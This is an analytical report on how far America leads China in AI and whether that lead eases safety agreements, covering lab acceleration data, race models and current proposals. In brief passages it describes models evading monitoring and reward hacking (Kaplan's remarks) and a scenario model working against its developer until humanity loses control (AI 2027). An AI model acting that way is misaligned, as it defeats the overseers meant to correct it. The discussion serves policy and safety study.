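Experiments may be the part of AI research that does not speed up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. That would slow the leader, but it would slow a follower with fewer chips more. Limits on experiments would therefore make very fast progress less likely and a longer American lead more likely.

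Diminishing returns would help the follower. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader has to keep increasing its research effort to keep improving at the same rate, while the follower can still copy the easier improvements.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according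 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave little weight to informal staff votes that put the personal speed-up as high as twelvefold.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The result also depends on how METR did the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices and was 1.4 with all developers' models included. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to the gap between countries, because part of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with other American companies.

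Researchers also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. These findings are compatible if the money went on staff and experiments, but then AI's share of the acceleration would be smaller than METR's guess.

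In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A laboratory seven months behind OpenAI in October would have had agents like those of March, which completed half the share of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents different work as the agents improved.

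Agents that complete research tasks do not necessarily find new ideas. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, though one said that an agent had suggested important ones. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute, implying that the agents are worth about as much to them as having 1.4 times the compute. This benefit is considerable, but much smaller than the 3.5-fold advantage in compute that Parrack estimates American laboratories already have.

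OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference may come from the choice of starting date rather than unusually fast improvement at OpenAI, because the public frontier also rose by more than 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

In October, Google DeepMind found no statistically significant speed-up in the growth of an internal index based on 92 tests, although AI wrote more than three-quarters of the company's production code. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) summarises the company's report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091 before. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute. People still had to edit about 88 per cent of code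 changes.

A month later the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving its recent gains (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google may have made real progress in between, and the 30 per cent rise that was not yet statistically significant in October could also be the beginning of the effect he described. But the October report was based on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu's remarks included no figure and his company was competing for customers.

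Naam thinks benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Using figures from inside the companies, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting index scores into task lengths gives estimates 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam's estimates are compatible with OpenAI's 46 per cent success rate on tasks of several hours, since 80 per cent is a much stricter standard. They suggest that agents still need frequent checking, which limits how much they can speed up a laboratory's work.

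Even solid proof that AI had doubled the speed of research at Anthropic would not show that America's lead was compounding, because AI may also be speeding up research at Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Public scores offer a partial test, since the gap in points should be growing if the lead is already compounding. On Epoch's September scores, America's lead grew from three points in January 2025 to almost 11 at the end of April 2026. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, which cut the lead to five points and left the model about four and a half months behind by Epoch's look-back rule. The best American score did not rise between 9 June and 1 September.

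That is evidence against compounding in the models that companies had released by the end of the summer, but weaker evidence about the models they had in development. METR's 1.9-fold estimate included unreleased models, and Anthropic's earlier estimate without the newest ones was 1.7. If American companies are pulling ahead internally, the public gap will show it only after they release the resulting models.

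### Bombs, satellites and missiles

Earlier races between two countries give a rough idea of how long technological leads last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used such races in *Superintelligence* (2014) to consider whether one AI project could pull decisively ahead of the others. The table gives the lags in five Cold War technologies, calculated from the dates of each country's first success.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag in months |
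|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | US, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 37 |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range test | Soviet Union, August 1957 | US, November 1958 | 15 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | US, May 1961 or February 1962 | 1 or 10 |

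Two of the lags depend on what counts as matching the leader. The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union first tested a true two-stage fusion bomb in 1955. Alan Shepard reached space in May 1961, but no American orbited the Earth, as Yuri Gagarin had, until John Glenn the following February. The median lag is nine months on the looser definitions and 15 months on the stricter ones, so China's lag in AI is fairly short by historical standards but not exceptional.

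Five cases are a small sample, and they all come from a period when two superpowers were spending heavily to match each other. The list also leaves out leads that never ended. America landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so since. The Soviet Union tried and gave up. A lead can last for decades if the follower stops trying. In AI, followers seem unlikely to stop while companies can make money from models slightly behind the best.

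AI could spread faster than these technologies did, because developers sell access to their models, which lets competitors study what the models can do. Soviet scientists had to rely on spies for details of the American bomb, and even with good spies they needed four years to match it. Software is easy to copy, whereas a country that wants a bomb must produce its own uranium or plutonium. A given level of AI capability also becomes cheaper to reach every year.

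Other features of AI could make a lead last longer. A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, and a developer can use its best model internally without showing it to anyone. Most importantly, AI has no obvious finishing point. Once the Soviet Union had a working fission bomb, America no longer had a nuclear monopoly, and a better American design could not restore it. A Chinese laboratory that matches GPT-5, however, may still be behind newer American models. The historical lags are therefore a reasonable guide to how long one capability stays exclusive, but they are of little use for predicting whether the leader will stay ahead.

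### Forecasts and how they have done

Few public forecasts of the gap are precise enough to score. In one of the clearest, State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake its American competitors on a major leaderboard. It set October 2026 as the date for grading the prediction and excluded wins in narrow categories. By the page's last update, Chinese models had reached the top five of the Arena's overall ratings but not first place. The prediction appears to have failed, although in August the best Chinese model was only three points from first place on Artificial Analysis's index.

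An earlier prediction on the same page, that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would beat it on a range of reasoning benchmarks, did better. DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 by very small margins, scoring 79.8 per cent to 79.2 on a mathematics competition and 49.2 to 48.9 on a set of programming problems. On Epoch's broader index, however, R1 was three points below o1. A forecaster who had chosen that index would have waited another six months for a Chinese model to pass o1.

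In June, Musk and Z.ai's Tang forecast that China would match the frontier of that time by early 2027 or sooner. Those forecasts are not due yet. If both meant Fable 5, a lead of average length, six and a half months, would end in late December 2026. In that case, Musk predicted little more than a continuation of the recent pattern, and Tang predicted that China would catch up slightly faster. The figures that Sacks and Trump gave for the American lead describe the present gap and are not forecasts.

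People have made more forecasts about the speed of AI research, which would affect the gap if only one side sped up. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that, though its range begins at 1.3. OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had succeeded, by its own definition. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

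Observers disagree about how accurate *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, has been. On thezvi's reading of the METR report, progress at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that agents can complete by a factor of more than 100. Naam is looking at how much an agent can do reliably without help and thezvi at the overall speed of research, so the scenario could be right about the speed even if it was wrong about the agents.

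In October, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement would begin within three to 12 months. If it began at an American laboratory in January 2027 and Chinese laboratories continued at their previous pace, a look-back lag of seven months would not start to grow until August.

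## Does a lead make a safety agreement easier or harder to reach?

A country that is ahead in AI has more room to be careful, but it also has less reason to bargain with the trailing country. Game theorists, who study how rivals respond to each other's choices, disagree about which effect is stronger. This is largely because they make different assumptions about what the trailing country can do while it is behind.

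### How much caution a lead can buy

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which describes a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

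Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win at safety level s, the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win, the follower would need a higher score, so its own safety level would have to be slightly below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. It has no reason to compete as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

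If the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, where Δ is the capability gap and e is the level of enmity, the follower can gain by reducing its own safety. The leader then reduces its safety too, and this continues until the leader's level has fallen to Δ/e. At an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 leaves the leader with a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a gap of 0.5 allows complete safety.

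In this model, a gap of 1 equals the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them would save a laboratory 14 months, a seven-month lead would be a gap of 0.5. If it would save two years, the same lead would be a gap of about 0.3, which at an enmity of 0.5 allows a safety level of about 0.6. Nobody has measured how long full precautions would delay a frontier laboratory, and the delay from existing rules varies a good deal. Abiri notes that Baidu waited about six months for China's mandatory security assessment of its chatbot ERNIE Bot, but most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

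The gap in the model is also between the two best teams, which are often both American. Since GPT-4, no American AI model has led its American competitors for much more than three months. A company that slows down alone therefore can't rely on the national lead of seven months. America can use its lead to be more cautious only if something, such as a law, slows all its leading laboratories together.

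Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to be safer than Δ/e, but they do not work out who would gain. The table shows this, calculated from their payoffs, for an enmity of 0.5 and an agreement under which the leader wins with complete safety.

| Gap | Leader's safety without an agreement | Leader's gain from the agreement | Follower's gain from the agreement | Follower's further gain from secretly breaking it |
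|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a closer race, both sides gain more from an agreement, but the follower can also gain more by breaking it. When the lead is large, the follower has no temptation to break an agreement, but neither side needs one. At an enmity of 1, the follower gains nothing from a safe victory by the leader, so it has no reason to sign, whatever the size of the gap.

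### Whether it helps to know the gap

Publishing measurements of the gap could make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues modelled how the risk of disaster depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with capabilities that vary randomly between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1, meaning that each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

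A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are close. Making capabilities public can therefore raise the risk, but it can lower the risk when enmity is lower and capability matters less. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities vary only between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when capabilities are public.

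In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k is a country's capability minus its safety level, the chance that country A beats country B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k_A − k_B)))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1 in k, country A wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level returns to the gap divided by enmity. When m is small, cutting corners on safety hardly improves a country's chances, so both countries are careful whatever the gap.

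In one simulation, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above 6. Below 6, public knowledge helped more often than it hurt, because countries that learned they were far apart in capability competed less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the 1950s as an example of a false estimate speeding up an arms race. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that America was far behind. When America learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 America had more than 1,000. An honest Soviet count might have prevented much of this build-up. In the space race, by contrast, accurate information sped up the competition, because the launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The paper has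 only one historical case for each combination of gap and information, so the cases illustrate the theory but are a very weak test of it.

The paper also considers races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. Both countries then invest less in safety, since each bears the whole cost of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. AI is probably closer to this case, because the follower's dangerous model remains dangerous after the leader builds a better one.

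### A follower that acts while it is behind

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a moderate lead can be worse than no lead. In their model, two countries learn about a technology over many rounds. In each round, a country can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version if it has learned enough to make that version safer. Either country can win or cause a disaster, including the one that is behind. A country that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk.

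A follower with almost no chance of winning tends to stay out of the race, so the risk is low. If enmity is high and the follower's older technology has a real chance of winning, the follower will gamble on a version of the technology it barely understands. Catching up makes it more careful, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. At moderate enmity, the follower stays out until it has caught up, so a gap is safer than a tie.

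This is a problem for attempts to lengthen America's lead through chip controls. If the controls worked, they might make China a frustrated follower well before they made it a hopeless one. China's AI models in 2026 are good enough that it hardly looks hopeless now. However, the theoretical model may not apply, because nobody knows whether a government could win anything decisive with AI that is several months behind the frontier.

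Safety research can also backfire in this model. In an example with fairly low enmity, both countries always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and neither deploys it if the chance is above about 20 per cent. Research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would make each deployment safer but increase the total risk of a disaster, because both countries would now deploy. Further improvements would reduce the total risk again.

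### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager also modelled an agreement directly. *The IAEA Solution* (2022) is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries without nuclear weapons to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Under the modelled AI agreement, the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

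As the gap grows, the follower becomes more willing to accept a bargain not to race, because it is less likely to win. The leader becomes less willing to share knowledge in return, because it has less to fear from a race. In one example, the bargain works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. If the gap is one, the follower prefers to race, and if it is three, the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A gap counted in discoveries can't be converted into months, so the size of China's lag doesn't show whether such a bargain is available.

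A safety agreement depends on the stakes as much as on the size of the gap. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing the race to a quarter of its original level, no gap could sustain an agreement, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything. The same is true if ordinary advances in AI are too profitable, because both sides then gain more by breaking the agreement, the follower by doing its own research and the leader by keeping its discoveries to itself.

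Paying the follower to stop can fail where sharing technology succeeds. The leader keeps advancing while the follower stands still, and eventually the follower is so far behind that its threat to resume racing no longer matters. The leader then has no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this will refuse the money at the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the follower close enough to remain a threat.

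Stafford and Trager see the same logic in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In their account, the nuclear powers offered civilian technology because several countries could have built a bomb within a decade, and most of those countries accepted because they were not yet too close to having one. Some scholars dispute that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. An AI agreement would also require more of the follower, which would have to let its rival reach the most powerful technology first. The United States would have to share AI technology with China, which its current policy is meant to prevent.

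### Spending the lead or waiting for parity

People who want to use America's lead for safety reason much as Armstrong and colleagues do, but measure the lead in months instead of as Δ. If American laboratories advanced at half of China's speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. If they stopped completely, it would last seven. Either way, they would gain seven months for safety work. A leader can also slow down first without immediately losing its lead, and doing so might persuade the follower that the offer of an agreement is serious.

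However, the follower may use the time to catch up and then refuse to sign. By then the leader would have used up the advantage that was supposed to give it bargaining power. The leader therefore has to negotiate quickly or keep some of its lead.

Others think an agreement is more likely when the two sides are nearly equal, because equal limits then leave neither behind. Cold War history seems to support this view. In 1964 America had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union and proposed a freeze, but the negotiations failed. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, and the two countries agreed to limits in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers satellites as another explanation. By 1972 they let each side count the other's missiles without sending inspectors. Both the balance of missiles and the means of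 counting them had changed, so these two cases can't show which change mattered more.

Parity also has the drawback shown in the table above. Two nearly equal countries have the most to gain from an agreement, but a little cheating can decide the race.

Sceptics doubt that an agreement is possible at any gap, because a leader has no reason to stop while it is winning and a follower will not agree to stay behind. The claim about leaders is too strong, since a leader may well sign an agreement that preserves its lead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three motives for negotiating (disarmament, stability and advantage) and describes how the Nixon administration combined them in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The claim about followers is harder to answer, because Chinese commentators quoted in the Global Times already suspect America of wanting an agreement that preserves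 its lead.

Coe and Vaynman's partial answer is that an arms race is expensive, so a country that expects to lose one would do better to accept the same result without the expense. This argument is weaker for AI, because a company that stops developing better models loses income as well as saving money. A country that is behind would probably want something in return for an agreement, such as chips or access to the leader's models.

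### How long the lead has to last

Abiri disputes an idea behind much opposition to AI regulation, that a short period of fast, unregulated development can produce a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase. Abiri calls this the durable lead assumption. Its defenders point to the cost of large data centres, chip controls, and the difficulty customers have in switching between companies' platforms.

Abiri replies that capabilities spread anyway, through cheaper training, open publication and researchers who change jobs. During 2024 the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. Both tests had become easy for the best models by then, so these figures overstate how much the gap narrowed. The six-month leads in Epoch AI's data are better evidence for Abiri's view.

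Short leads are an argument against giving up safety rules for speed, but they also weaken the case for using a lead to slow down and work on safety, because the leader has only a few months before its rivals catch up. America has stayed ahead by opening a new lead each time the old one ended, and a slowdown would interrupt the work that produces new leads.

Abiri concedes that giving up safety rules might be rational if even one year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a country could do with a short lead, and it can't be settled just by measuring how long the lead is.

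### Races for a decisive lead

If a short lead could be decisive, the follower has a strong reason to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue that a rival would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country dominance. The rival could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

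On this view, a larger lead does not make the leader safe, because the follower only has to be able to damage a data centre. The threat of such damage could also give the leader a reason to negotiate, even when the follower has no hope of catching up.

However, the follower would have to recognise the decisive project in time, and a training run is much harder to interpret than a missile launch. A developer with backup copies might lose only weeks to a cyberattack. It could also hide or scatter its computers, which would make the follower more nervous and a mistaken attack more likely. The threat of sabotage may therefore discourage an open bid for dominance, but it seems a poor substitute for an agreement.

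Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, defeats its own purpose. The race makes sense only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and governments understand this and act rationally. On the same assumptions, a government that was losing might start a war to avoid defeat. Haste would also make developers more likely to lose control of the AI, and a successful project could give a few people at home too much power. Katzke and Futerman conclude that America and China face a problem of trust, in which each would prefer to hold back if the other did too.

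This conclusion holds only if both governments take the dangers seriously. A government that believed in the decisive advantage but not in the loss of control might still gamble on winning, especially if it thought its rival would back down. Beijing may not believe in the decisive advantage. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. If so, China would have less reason to attack an American project, but the United States would also have no Chinese competitor to race.

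### What inspectors would learn

Arms control has been rare whatever the balance of power, and Coe and Vaynman attribute this mainly to the difficulty of inspections. A country will trust an agreement only if it can see enough of the other's activity to detect cheating. But inspectors who can see that much may also learn things that would help their own side in a war or a renewed arms race. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is intrusive enough to deter cheating and still safe for the country being inspected. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that an agreement would always be possible if inspectors could learn only whether a country was cheating, however much it stood to gain from doing so.

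Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The office that concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so investigating it would have shown inspectors how to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. They reached no agreement on armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had.

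American and Soviet negotiators later got round the problem for medium-range missiles by dropping a proposal for "anytime anywhere" inspections and agreeing to narrower ones. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The three settings that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is evidently common, though other obstacles may have mattered too.

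In AI, a large gap could make inspections harder for both sides to accept. The leader has more valuable methods to hide, and the follower might catch up by learning them. The follower may not want inspectors to discover how few chips it has. Two equal countries would have less to learn from each other, though each would still want to protect its commercial secrets.

Better inspections would help only governments that already want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a tension that the economist Thomas Schelling identified: both sides benefit from cooperating, but each wants the best terms for itself. A country that expects the gap to move in its favour has a reason to wait. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest at home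 can make arms control possible.

### Size, durability or neither

The size of the gap affects how cautious the leader can be without an agreement, how tempting it is for the follower to cheat, and whether a trade of technology for restraint suits both sides. But the size of the gap is not enough to predict any of these effects. The first depends on how many months the precautions would delay the leader, and the others also depend on the enmity between the two sides and on what each expects to win or lose.

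Durability matters more for the plan to use the lead for safety, because the lead has to outlast the negotiations. It also determines whether waiting is attractive, since a leader that expects to pull further ahead can hold out for better terms, and so can a follower that expects to catch up. Abiri's objection is also about durability, and it would apply to a lead of any size that disappeared within months.

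The argument of *The Manhattan Trap* requires only that two governments believe winning would be decisive, so it applies even if the gap between them is small or temporary. The threat of sabotage also depends on that belief, and on whether the follower can reach the leader's data centres. The obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe would remain even if the two countries had equal capabilities, because each would still have to let the other's inspectors in.

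## What do current proposals and negotiations assume about the gap?

Three plans for restraining AI came out on 30 November 2026. OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable models may become. Dario Amodei proposed an American law that would make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on human control of AI. The plans make quite different assumptions about how far America is ahead of China and how long its lead will last.

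### OpenAI's common limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued that even an AI system that shared human values could escape human control if it far exceeded human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes their two principles. The first is that developers should agree on how far AI may surpass people, and raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with evidence that people can still monitor what a model does.

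OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards. Common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), though this applies only to rivals that sign. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes, the proposal gives governments no specific role. It also leaves open where the first limit would be set, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

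If no Chinese developer signed, the American companies could wait at the limit only until a Chinese model reached it. At the rates of progress considered earlier, that would take roughly five to ten months. The proposal therefore assumes either that Moonshot, Z.ai and the others will join, or that American developers can improve their monitoring in that time.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each position in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

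loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other AI techniques harness the intelligence that models gain by learning to predict text. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a METR employee considered perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone for this reason.

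Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) called the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage after pre-training. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

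| Model | Pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue unintended goals.

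GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but were 22 points apart, nearly three times the usual distance between the best American and Chinese models. Two countries could therefore obey an agreed loss limit and end up further apart than they are now, or the follower could overtake the leader without breaking the limit. Any gains a Chinese laboratory made through distillation would also hardly affect its loss, because distillation mostly improves the later stages of training.

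The figures would be easier to check for the follower's models than for the leader's. Outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's published figures because they come from internal code, and Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. But when a Chinese developer publishes the parameters of a pre-trained model, anyone can measure its perplexity on any text.

Kaplan would combine benchmarks of the finished model, tests of its ability to evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors stationed on site, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successor. The auditors would need to see inside the laboratory, so extending this system to China would raise the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors may learn more than whether the other side is cheating.

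### Amodei's waiting periods and chip controls

Amodei would give the state a much larger role. Under his proposed law, public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting rule and postponed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so outsiders can't verify the delay.

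An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, so each wait would shorten America's lead, though by less than the full 90 days, because research would continue with the older model. If the new model made research 1.5 times as fast, researchers would do in 90 days with the older model what would have taken 60 days with the new one, so they would lose 30 days. With two such waits a year, a seven-month lead would last three and a half years if Chinese laboratories progressed as fast as American ones would have without the waits. If each new model tripled the speed of research, the lead would last less than two years. Waiting loses the most time when AI speeds up research most, which is also when Amodei thinks it is most necessary.

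Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, he argued that chip controls could determine whether China has the most powerful models or only America and its allies do. He thought even a temporary lead might become durable, because AI would help to build better AI. Anthropic's paper *2028* makes a similar argument. The argument holds only if the gap depends heavily on chips, and it is much stronger if leads compound. Chip controls may explain a third to a half of China's lag, which would make them useful but far from decisive, and the models released up to the end of the summer showed no sign that the lead was compounding.

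Anthropic's restraint is weak evidence that a country can safely give up some of its lead. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as writing that the company has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. That was a lead over all competitors, including American ones. When Anthropic delays a model, America's position relative to China hardly changes as long as OpenAI or Google has one about as good. A law that delayed all three companies would affect that position more.

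### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, tells the most detailed story of a country using its lead to work on safety. In autumn 2027, a fictional American company finds evidence that its best model is working against it, while a Chinese competitor is about two months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the company continues development and humanity loses control. In the other, it shuts the model down, returns to an older one and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. To preserve the lead, the American government adds other laboratories' chips to the project, which raises the company's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent.

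The two-month American lead in the story is much shorter than China's real lag, but AI there makes about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. The lead therefore equals more than eight years of progress at the old speed, and the safety researchers have AI assistants that work equally fast. The plan fails if the Chinese competitor is only two weeks behind, or if safety work does not speed up too, since two months of ordinary research would probably achieve little. The Chinese model is misaligned too, so if the United States fell behind, a misaligned AI would take the lead.

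### A halt, and the Manchester Compact

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have America and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, tracks AI chips and prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer.

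The lead matters little to this proposal, because both countries passed the limit long ago. By the earlier estimates, GPT-4 used about 21 times as much compute as the limit allows, and Kimi K3 about 24 times. The draft instead assumes that superintelligence would be as deadly for the country that built it as for everyone else, so being first would bring no benefit. A government that thought it could control the technology would have a strong reason to refuse the agreement or cheat on it.

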